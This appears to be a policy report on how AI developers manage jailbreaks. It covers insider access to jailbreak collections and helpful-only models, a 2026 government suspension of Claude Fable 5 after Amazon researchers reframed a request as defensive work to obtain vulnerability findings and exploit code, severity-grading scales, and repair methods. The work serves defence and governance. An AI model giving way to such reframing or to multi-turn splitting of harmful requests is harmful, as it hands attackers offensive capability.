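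For someone who wants to do harm, a helpful-only model is more useful than a jailbreak in almost every way. It doesn't refuse, so they don't have to disguise their prompts, which can make a model's answers worse.

The strength of this objection depends on how many employees can use helpful-only models. Forethought writes that "employees" get them, but the OpenAI passage it cites establishes only that the models exist. Jailbreaks add little to the insider risk if nearly everyone has access, but they could add a lot to the risk from other employees if only a few dozen evaluators do. Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators how many employees have access, among other figures.

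A company can supervise access to a model much more easily than it can supervise what people know. It runs the helpful-only model itself, so it can log every request and close an employee's account on their last day. But someone who remembers a jailbreak can use it from home, through a private account on the public product. Suppose an employee who was never given a helpful-only model leaves the company knowing a prompt that produces working malware. The company has no helpful-only access to withdraw, and the prompt still works because the team that maintains the classifiers doesn't know about it.

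Companies could do what the reply describes, but they may not be doing it. Forethought and Delaney et al. recommend logging, but their recommendations don't show that any developer logs every request to its helpful-only models or that anyone reads the logs. An employee who copies the weights before leaving can also keep helpful-only access, which would be far worse than remembering a prompt. And a former employee with a jailbreak has to use it as an ordinary customer, so the developer's usual monitoring may still catch them and the developer can ban the account.

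Known jailbreaks probably add little to what a current employee with helpful-only access could do. They matter more for staff without that access, for contractors and for people who have left. They would also matter more if developers restricted helpful-only models, as Forethought recommends, because a jailbreak would then be one of the few ways left for an employee to get unguarded help.

### Controls and what they would cost

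Most of the controls a developer could apply to its jailbreak collection are proposals, usually meant for controlling access to models. They would need to be adapted for jailbreaks, and each would make some research slower or harder.

A company could require anyone who finds a working jailbreak to enter it in a central register. This is a proposal, though OpenAI's use of collected attacks implies that it records at least some of its findings. The register would go further than the logging that Delaney and colleagues suggest, which covers how people use models. It would have solved the problem at Larkfield, provided the help desk knew about it, and it could later hold the status of each fix. The main drawback is that reporting interrupts testing. A red team may produce dozens of variants in an afternoon, and testers who must fill in a form for each will probably report fewer of them, so one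 entry per technique seems more realistic. The register would also put the company's most dangerous prompts in one place, making it a target for theft. The company could reduce this risk by letting most staff see that an entry exists while keeping the prompts in a separate store.

Under need-to-know access, staff see only the jailbreaks their work requires. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report their criteria for access to internal models, and Charnock and colleagues want them to disclose any tiers of access. Applying such tiers to jailbreak records is a proposal. Many staff could work with less than the full text. Someone comparing two models needs to know how often the attacks succeeded, which doesn't require reading them. An engineer working on the chemistry classifier may not need the hacking prompts. But restricting access makes it harder for researchers to find a common cause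 behind different attacks. If nobody can see the whole collection, the company may block variants one at a time when a single change to the training would have stopped many of them.

Requiring two people to approve access would prevent one employee from opening the most sensitive records alone. Forethought proposes that access to guardrail-free models could require permission from several people, and Delaney and colleagues list multi-party authorisation among the safeguards for sensitive operations, but neither describes a developer that uses it for jailbreaks. Approving each query would be unworkable for automated testing, in which an attacking agent may send hundreds of requests for a single task. A developer could instead require a second person to approve each project, and again before anyone exports the whole collection. This would still delay urgent work, such as reproducing a serious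 report at the weekend, and would not restrict the use of jailbreaks that people remember.

Forethought suggests the more drastic option of not training guardrail-free models at all. This would remove the easiest route to misuse, but evaluators use helpful-only models to find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Without these models, evaluators would have to get past refusals some other way, most obviously with jailbreaks. The company might then have fewer dangerous models but more people with working jailbreaks, which could be worse overall. Forethought also points out that technical staff often fine-tune models (train them further) for their research, which can remove guardrails even if the company didn't plan to have an unguarded version.

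Auditing queries means checking afterwards what staff asked the models. Forethought suggests allowing some research with both harmless and harmful uses by default, but logging it and later comparing the logs with each person's official duties. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report whether they log all interactions and look for unusual patterns. Anthropic has systems for monitoring AI agents that work inside the company. David Rein of METR, which evaluates AI models, attacked part of those systems for three weeks and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. The monitoring of agents doesn't establish that Anthropic reviews its employees' own queries in the same way.

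Red teams are especially hard to audit because their normal work looks like misuse. An auditor who sees a tester asking for ransomware has to know whether the tester's project called for it, and an alarm that goes off for every tester every day is useless. Auditors could compare queries with assigned projects, but that would discourage testers from following up unexpected ideas, which is how people find many new attacks. Auditors would also see the jailbreaks in the logs, so more people would know them.

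The last possibility is to retest models when staff leave. Shortly before or after someone's last day, the company would rerun the jailbreaks that person had worked with against every model it still sells, and block the serious ones that still work. This proposal responds to the problem that people remember jailbreaks after they leave, and it depends on a register of who has seen what. Rerunning old attacks should take little work if the company has automated its tests. Fixes would have larger drawbacks, because a stricter classifier may block more honest customers and engineers would have less time to look for new weaknesses. Retesting also can't cover an idea that the employee never wrote down. A developer that loses testers regularly might do better to rerun its whole collection on a fixed schedule, which would also catch old jailbreaks that work again after a model update.

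## The Claude Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

Claude Fable 5 was on public sale for less than four days before a jailbreak report led the US government to force it offline. The public evidence consists mainly of Anthropic's statements, some testimony to Congress, and accounts from anonymous officials, company insiders and one outside expert who read the report. The main dates are well established, but Anthropic and the government disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and how Anthropic responded to it.

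### From the release to the order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), it had told the government the date several times and heard no objection. Anthropic itself claimed explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). In the same article, an administration official complained that the company had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. This is true, but Anthropic had said at the launch that it expected some jailbreaks.

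Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models, began testing Fable 5 shortly after its release. They framed a request as defensive work and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

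The finding reached the government on Thursday 11 June. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a White House call scheduled about something else, and that officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. But Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, the administration had asked the company for feedback. Amazon declined to give details. Either way, Anthropic had at most two days to deal with the report before the government heard of it, far less than the embargo in an ordinary coordinated disclosure.

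At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. CNAS later wrote that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model. The news reports, however, establish only that those companies raised concerns, and Anthropic understood that the government had received a single potential jailbreak.

Events then moved quickly on Friday 12 June.

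| Time (US Eastern) | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Senior officials meet about the model, then try to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | Officials, in Politico |
| About noon | Officials first ask for Amodei, who is on the phone within 75 minutes | A person close to Anthropic, in Politico |
| 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | An Anthropic source, in Axios |
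| 5:21 p.m. | The export-control order arrives | Anthropic |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get government approval before letting any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States. US export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to a technology as an export even if the person lives in the country, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

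A ban on foreign users had therefore become a complete shutdown. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse two days later. The US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to prove it had already fixed the problem, but that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) found its changes insufficient and asked for more.

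In its account of 30 June, Anthropic mentioned only CAISI's praise for the safeguards and left out the government's apparent rejection of an earlier repair. The praise and the rejection are compatible, since safeguards can be strong overall and still let one reported technique through.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, which included more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, which suggests that officials found it easier to approve a short list of users than to decide whether Fable 5's safeguards were good enough for the public.

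Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls on both models, and it restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. S&P Global (2026) calls this a partial reversal, possibly because Mythos 5 remained restricted in practice. Anthropic was still working with the government on extending access to its other domestic and foreign partners.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

The administration considered it a threat to national security. A White House official told Politico that officials ran Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt they had "proof". David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, publicly rejected the view that the jailbreak was simple or not serious. Another official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, even a small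 hole in Fable 5's safeguards is worrying because the model behind them is Mythos-level.

The officials offered little technical evidence in public. Anthropic said the order contained no specifics, and most of the officials who defended it spoke anonymously. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended it by name. In July he told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of the model's spread, S&P Global reports. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI.

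Anthropic argued from the start that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers almost nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, described the result as a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. On 30 June Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all identified the same vulnerabilities. Those three could also produce the exploit demonstration, as could every other model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

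Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the output in Amazon's report provided little uplift. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because a task that every model can do doesn't show what the strongest model might add. If someone had used the same technique on a bank's software containing a flaw that only a model as capable as Mythos could find, Fable 5's classifiers might or might not have blocked the request. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparison does not settle this case.

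Anthropic's first statement also omitted the exploit demonstration, which it disclosed on 30 June. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, people familiar with Amazon's concerns said the concerns centred on this kind of exploit code. Security teams often write such code to understand a flaw and check a repair, but the classification Anthropic published in July lists writing exploits among the requests that Fable 5 should block. The company's view that the jailbreak was minor is therefore easier to accept for the list of vulnerabilities than for the demonstration.

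### Katie Moussouris's reading of the report

Katie Moussouris founded the security firm Luta Security and helped write the international standards for handling software vulnerabilities. She sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

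According to Moussouris, the researchers gave several models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused one request but answered when they framed the work as defensive. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris concluded that the model was doing what defenders need it to do. She did not consider this a bypass of the safeguards and thought any attempt to stop it would make the model worse for defence.

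Moussouris's account warrants some caution because Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, although she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Axios reports that administration officials viewed her as a "radical Democrat", but this does not address her technical points. Her description largely agrees with the one Anthropic published two weeks later.

Moussouris's conclusions are partly right. If Fable 5 refused a request and then did much the same work when it was described differently, the rewording got past a safeguard, and Anthropic calls the technique a bypass. Anthropic also blocked it, so some repair was possible. But the new classifier causes more false alarms, which are the kind of damage to defensive work that she had predicted.

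Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris, one of the signatories, acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report. The letter is therefore better evidence of how much defenders value these models than of how serious the jailbreak was. But its organiser, Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, had spoken to technical staff involved. He told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

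Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the same technique. It was unclear what evidence officials had, and Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations. The allegation would make the case much more serious if true, but it deserves little weight without supporting evidence.

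The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. The White House told Axios that, weeks before the order, the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls over a foreign telecoms company's access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Some officials may have seen Amazon's finding as confirmation of what they already believed.

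### What Anthropic knew, and whether it refused to act

Anthropic probably knew about the technique before the order arrived. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon had notified the company, and during Friday's calls Anthropic officials were already arguing that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same. It is less certain that Anthropic had the written report by then. In its statement that evening, the company said it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis for the order, but did not say when it had done so.

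The evidence from Moussouris doesn't settle when Anthropic received the report. She wrote that Anthropic had "recently" shared the paper with her and that nobody had expected an export control, which suggests she received it before the order. But Axios places her involvement after the shutdown. The safest conclusion is that Anthropic had the report by Friday night and may have had it earlier.

Anthropic also said on Friday that the government had given it only "verbal evidence". CNAS repeated the phrase without mentioning that Anthropic had reviewed a written report. Both of Anthropic's statements can be true if the report came from someone other than the government, most likely Amazon. The phrase therefore describes only what officials had provided, not everything Anthropic knew.

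The sources disagree most sharply about whether Anthropic refused to act. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was "we're not going to do anything", while a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. A senior White House official told Politico that officials had begged the company for hours to work with them. A person close to Anthropic replied that officials had not begged, but had set a 90-minute deadline and given no details of the threat.

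A deadline set at 1 p.m. would have expired at 2:30, almost three hours before the order arrived, so officials could have issued an ultimatum and then spent the afternoon trying to persuade Anthropic to comply. Amodei took part in three calls, in which he defended the safeguards and asked for more time and information, according to Politico. He did not commit to withdrawing the model, and Bessent told him that this was a "bad decision".

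Anthropic clearly did not withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but that is different from refusing to repair it. A repair within 90 minutes was probably impossible, since the company was still making changes during more than two weeks of talks. It could have paused the model while it investigated, as the administration wanted. Anthropic objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop new releases if every company had to do it. This is a serious argument against a general rule, but a weaker one against a pause of a day or two while the two sides compared evidence, though it is unclear whether officials ever offered one that short.

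### What Anthropic promised afterwards

When the controls ended, Anthropic made several commitments about how it would handle later jailbreaks:

- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and notify the appropriate parts of the US government.
- It will share the safeguards it builds in response, so that the government can test them independently.
- It is creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.
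- For the most severe jailbreaks, it will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity.
- It will give government testers expanded access before release to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them.

It also agreed to take part in a government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, created under an executive order of 2 June.

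These promises are voluntary, and the first leaves Anthropic much discretion because it sets no specific deadline and does not define "significant". Anthropic considered Amazon's finding minor, so a literal reading of the promise might not have required it to report the jailbreak that led to the suspension. A shared severity scale, such as the one Anthropic drafted in July, could reduce this discretion.

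Anthropic had already shared new safeguards for testing once, when CAISI examined the June classifier before Fable 5 returned. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has kept its promise to notify, because such notices would normally be confidential. Anthropic's reported decision in September not to let the UK's AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release would not break these promises, which concern the US government.

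The government has kept the option of acting again. The June executive order sets up a voluntary process in which developers can share a model with officials up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the process, according to S&P Global.

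## How the severity of a jailbreak is graded

In June 2026 Anthropic called the Amazon jailbreak minor, while US officials treated it as a threat to national security. The two sides had no common scale for comparing their views. Anthropic later wrote that there was no agreed way for developers to decide which findings to work on first or for governments to decide when to act. At the start of July it published an early draft of a scale for cybersecurity, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It is working on the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos for defensive work.

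### The four axes

A CJS grade starts with four scores. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets from the jailbreak, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon someone could do damage with it.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same (0) | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused (4) |
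| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks the same technique works on | One vulnerability only (0) | Several different targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Much skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential (0) | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

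Anthropic measures capability gain against what attackers already have, such as vulnerability scanners and public collections of exploits. It also lowers the score for poor-quality output. If a jailbroken model reports 50 possible flaws and only three are real, for example, the attacker needs an expert to pick those out.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization both involve expertise, the first in hacking and the second in using language models. For example, a technique that lets experienced hackers work much faster but takes weeks of careful prompting to operate would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

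Breadth matters partly because an attacker can reuse a broad technique against many targets. Many attacks also have several steps, and a broad technique is more likely to cover all of them.

### From four scores to one level

The grader scores capability gain first. If the score is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, or "Informational", no matter how broad, easy or well known it is. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model helps with SQL injection (an attack that slips commands to a database through an input field) of a kind that common tutorials already teach (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

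If the jailbreak provides some capability gain, the grader adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level: Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic's example of a Critical jailbreak is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so adding points is roughly like multiplying risks. A zero for breadth, ease or discoverability therefore makes a jailbreak less serious, but only a zero for capability gain makes it harmless.

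Adding the scores also means that a high score on one axis can make up for a low score on another. A fairly weak jailbreak that anyone can look up and use might get the same total as a powerful one that is secret and hard to use. The two call for different responses, so a developer that reports only the final level leaves out much of what readers would want to know.

The total sets a minimum. The grader can raise the level if the scores seem to understate the real risk, but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

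- The jailbreak has produced something dangerous enough to need a response of its own, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely deployed software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no near-term way to block it.
- An attacker could combine it with other open findings to do much more harm.

This rule prevents a developer from arguing a grade down after adding up the scores. It does much less to prevent the developer from scoring too low, and most of the judgment goes into the scores. By far the most important judgment is whether there is any capability gain at all, because a developer that decides there is none doesn't have to score anything else.

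### The same output at two different times

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how capability gain depends on the date. Log4Shell was a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java logging component, and became public in December 2021.

Anthropic grades a jailbreak as CJS-0 if it gets a present-day model to find Log4Shell, because every scanner already detects that flaw and the attacker gains no capability. It would grade a jailbreak with the same result as more severe if it had happened in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw.

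This does not conflict with the rule against lowering a grade. The rule limits the grader's discretion within one assessment, while the Log4Shell example compares assessments made years apart.

A moving baseline makes sense for a developer deciding what to block. Stopping a model from finding flaws that a free scanner can find protects almost nobody and causes more false alarms. Anthropic used the same reasoning in June when it argued that weaker models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report.

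Deciding what to compare is difficult because a report usually contains both a technique and a few samples of what it produced. Weaker models may match the samples, as they did with Amazon's, but this doesn't show what the technique could produce on a harder problem. Before recording a zero, a grader should therefore try the technique on tasks that weaker tools fail. The grader should also retest it when the developer releases a stronger model, since the same technique could then produce something new.

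The baseline should also exclude other companies' jailbroken models. Otherwise, if one technique worked on two companies' models, each company could cite the other's model as an existing tool and score the jailbreak as zero.

### Secrecy and the discoverability score

A technique gets zero for discoverability if finding it takes months of specialist work "and/or" a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. It gets the full score once it is public. According to Mitchell, techniques that a standard red-team effort would find score in between. A leak therefore raises the grade of a confidential technique, even though the prompt and the model haven't changed.

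Giving a widely available jailbreak a higher grade is reasonable if the grade is supposed to measure how urgent the jailbreak is today. Suppose a team receives two equally powerful jailbreaks. A government tester found one after months of work and told only the developer, while the other is spreading on social media. The team should fix the public one first, because thousands of people could use it that afternoon.

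A zero for discoverability is much less reasonable when the technique is secret but easy to find. Suppose a tester gets past the safeguards of the invented company Larkfield AI by combining a few published tricks in an afternoon, then reports the result privately and promises not to tell anyone. On a literal reading of "and/or", the technique gets a zero, though anyone else could find it in an afternoon. The case is realistic because FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on one model by combining public techniques. AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 raises the same problem. AISI is presumably the sort of reporter Anthropic has in mind, but its experts needed only a few hours to develop the version that worked on single questions.

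A reporter who has kept quiet about a jailbreak will probably continue to, but that silence is poor evidence about whether others have the technique. Criminals who find it independently have no reason to announce it, so the developer may keep the score at zero long after the technique has spread. The technique can also leak through a contractor, a former employee or a break-in.

Giving a secret jailbreak a low grade could make matters worse. If a developer fixes jailbreaks in order of severity, the secret one will stay open for longer, which gives other people more time to find it. Its grade will go up when it leaks, but by then attackers will have it.

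The grader may raise the level in such cases but is not required to. It would be safer to give a zero only when the technique is both confidential and hard to find. A developer could also grade each confidential jailbreak a second time, as if the technique were public, and use that grade to decide how quickly to fix it.

### How software flaws are scored

Software security already has something like this second grade. Anthropic pointed to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual way of rating software flaws, as an example of an agreed standard. CVSS gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, Base metrics describe properties of the flaw that stay constant over time, Threat metrics describe properties that change, and Environmental metrics describe a particular user's systems.

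CVSS keeps its metric groups separate and defaults to the worst case for threat and environment unless someone supplies better information. CJS combines lasting and temporary properties in one total, and its discoverability score has a less cautious default, close to the best case, when a trusted reporter keeps the jailbreak private.

CVSS also has well-known problems. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that it measures theoretical severity without accounting for whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or can reach the affected system. The newsletter cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced CVSS-driven repair rules for federal agencies with a decision framework that accounts for more context. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability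 that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

This criticism only partly applies to CJS, because two of its axes concern how likely an attack is. But CJS doesn't account for where a model is running. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same jailbreak is far more dangerous on a model that can act on a company's production systems without supervision than on a customer-service chatbot. The developer can't assess every customer's deployment, so customers would have to adjust the grade themselves. The newsletter predicts that most won't, because most never did so with CVSS.

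Scoring systems also measure breadth differently. The one described in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* counts how many models and vendors a technique affects. CJS counts the offensive tasks a technique works on, so a jailbreak that worked on ten companies' models would get no extra points for breadth. A developer repairing its own model may not need to know how many models and vendors are affected, but a government deciding whom to warn would.

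### The CNAS axes and the industry's later draft

CNAS published its own proposal on 26 June, four days before Anthropic outlined its four criteria. CNAS wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency, rather than developers, to judge each jailbreak on four axes:

- Universality is whether it works for one prompt, for many in one field, or across several fields.
- Depth is whether it works for a single question, a longer conversation or extended work by an AI agent.
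- Unlocks are how dangerous the resulting content is. Content that people can already get elsewhere counts as low.
- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

The Frontier Model Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework followed in November. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the grader scores each of four components from 0 to 3, then combines the scores into a rating from low to critical.

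| Question | CJS | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can an attacker do that was out of reach before? | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope |
| How far into a long task does it work? | No separate axis | Depth | No separate component |
| How much skill does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | Partly diffusion | Ease of deployment |
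| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |

The CNAS axes are better for describing a jailbreak than for ranking it. For example, they separate the breadth of AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 from its limited depth. CJS would reflect the limited depth only indirectly, perhaps as a lower score for ease because the attacker has to do the remaining steps. But CNAS proposed no formula for combining its axes, so two officials could agree on all four and still disagree about how strongly to respond.

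Secrecy lowers the CNAS rating too, since a jailbreak that only one team can obtain has low diffusion. But CNAS doesn't add its axes into a total, so low diffusion doesn't automatically cancel out dangerous content. The CNAS axes can also cover biological and chemical weapons, while CJS and the Forum's draft are only for cybersecurity.

The Forum's draft closely resembles CJS, including the moving baseline. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but the publication could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the draft. A few of the differences look like improvements. The top score for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards, which a developer can test directly by running both. The top score for scope requires the technique to work in at least two unrelated kinds of attack without being redesigned.

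Jailbreaks that take a great deal of computing, privileged access or specialised infrastructure to find get the lowest score for discovery. Tom's Hardware describes this score as depending on how hard the jailbreak is to find, and doesn't mention whether the person who reported it promised to keep it secret. If the full draft works this way, a jailbreak that is secret but easy to find would no longer get a zero.

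The Forum also stresses that a zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, and that developers should still handle it under their ordinary usage policies and security ratings. This clarification is useful because the word "Informational" could easily suggest that no one needs to do anything.

Neither draft is an established standard yet. The Forum set 21 December as the deadline for comments on its first version, and many AI companies and testing organisations already have their own rating systems. OpenAI, for example, referred to "high-severity" cyber jailbreaks in its GPT-5.5 system card before either draft existed. Some observers are also wary of who is writing the rules. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* makes this complaint in its title, although it agrees with Anthropic that the June jailbreak was minor at most. The newsletter Resilient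 Cyber favours having an independent body maintain the scale and suggests OWASP, a security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author acknowledges that he is a founding member of that project.

### Who does the grading

Even with a good scale, developers are still grading their own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies often use unpublished rubrics, which differ so much that one company's most serious finding might barely interest another. They also think companies have a reason to grade too low, because companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. They report that developers listen to findings from Gleave's FAR.AI but dispute how severe they are. The incentive they describe is real, but they represent one side of these disputes, and a developer that contests a grade may sometimes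 be right.

The problem is worse for biology and chemistry, where CJS doesn't apply. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which covers jailbreaks of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, refers to an "internal grading rubric" for how detailed and accurate the answers are, which Anthropic applies at its own discretion. In its January classifier study, the company did explain how it scored answers against a similar checklist. The criteria themselves are harder to publish, because a checklist for grading answers about making a nerve agent is partly a set of instructions for making one.

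Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish rubrics detailed enough for an expert in the field to tell whether a finding counts as high severity. In biology, this would require some compromise, such as publishing the general standard and showing the detailed checklist only to vetted experts. They also propose letting researchers who disagree with a grade appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and published statistics would include the number of overrides, so a company that regularly graded too low would damage its reputation. In the longer term, they would like an outside clearinghouse to do the grading with help from specialists.

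A public rubric is a weak check on a developer's grades if nobody can appeal them. Anyone can now read how CJS works, but only a small group has the report needed to apply it to a particular jailbreak. Katie Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, and Anthropic had chosen her. An expert hearing an appeal would need the full report, access to the model and enough time to try the technique on harder tasks. It would also help if someone other than the developer chose the expert.

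CNAS proposes government graders, who would be independent of the developer but not necessarily neutral. A developer might be inclined to grade severity too low, but officials might be inclined to grade it too high if they had already threatened the company with export controls, as the White House said it had done with Anthropic before the Amazon report.

Developers could make their grades easier to check, without revealing the jailbreak technique, by publishing the score on each axis and the tools they used as the baseline. Anthropic came close to this in June when it named the eight other models that could reproduce the exploit demonstration. An appeal wouldn't have to delay a repair, since the developer could act on the higher of the two grades until the expert decided.

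## How a known jailbreak is tracked and fixed

A jailbreak report usually contains a prompt that worked and the answers it produced. The developer's fix has to cover more than that prompt, because the next attacker will probably word it differently. Developers have described parts of this work publicly, but other parts, such as how often they should repeat a test, are inferred here from what a sound fix requires.

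### From one prompt to a repair

Engineers first run the reported prompt many times against the same model, with the same safeguards customers get. The model's answers vary, so they need to measure how often the prompt works. Suppose it works once in 20 attempts. Even without a repair, it would fail 20 times in a row about 36% of the time, so 20 straight failures after a repair are only weak evidence that the repair worked.

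Developers then work out which parts of the prompt matter and write variants that keep those parts, because a fix that blocks only the original wording can miss them. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report on FAR.AI's comparison of four leading models, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) adapted publicly known techniques instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have blocked the widely circulated prompts word for word. The adapted versions still worked well on two of the models.

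The engineers should train on some of the variants and keep the rest for testing. If they train on all of them, they can't tell whether the safeguard has learned to recognise the technique or only the examples.

The developer can retrain a classifier, the model itself or both. Retraining a classifier doesn't change the model's answers to other requests, though the classifier may wrongly block some of them. Retraining the model may remove more of the underlying weakness, but it can also change how the model behaves on unrelated subjects, so the developer has more to retest.

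The best fix may also be in a layer of defense that the attack did not have to get past. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's private reasoning, which can show that it is complying with a harmful request even when the final answer is disguised. They also recommend filtering based on the whole conversation, since an attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff retrained a classifier to block fewer harmless requests. They spent several weeks rewriting its "constitution", the rules that separate allowed content from blocked content. They asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally blocked harmful requests and professional research with possible harmful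 uses. A developer could fix a jailbreak with the same steps by tightening the rules instead of loosening them.

### Measures that work sooner

The jailbreak keeps working while engineers train and test a fix. A developer can limit the damage in the meantime, but the quick measures either inconvenience honest customers or let some attacks through.

A developer can block a whole subject and send those requests to a weaker model. Anthropic did this as a precaution, not in response to a jailbreak, when it released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It narrowed the block in August. Anthropic estimates that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. A developer could do the same on the day it confirms a serious jailbreak and restore the harmless parts of the subject later.

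Rerouting helps only if the weaker model is less useful to the attacker. When Fable 5's new cybersecurity classifier blocked a request, Anthropic rerouted it to Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could reproduce the output in Amazon's report, so rerouting may have made little difference for that output. It was more useful for keeping attackers from using capabilities that Fable 5 had and Opus 4.8 lacked.

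The developer can also search its stored conversations for the technique and ban the accounts that used it. This doesn't affect other customers and may show whether anyone was using the jailbreak before the report arrived. But a banned attacker can try to open another account, and the developer can only search conversations it has kept. Anthropic lets eligible business customers use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, so a later search presumably can't cover their past conversations.

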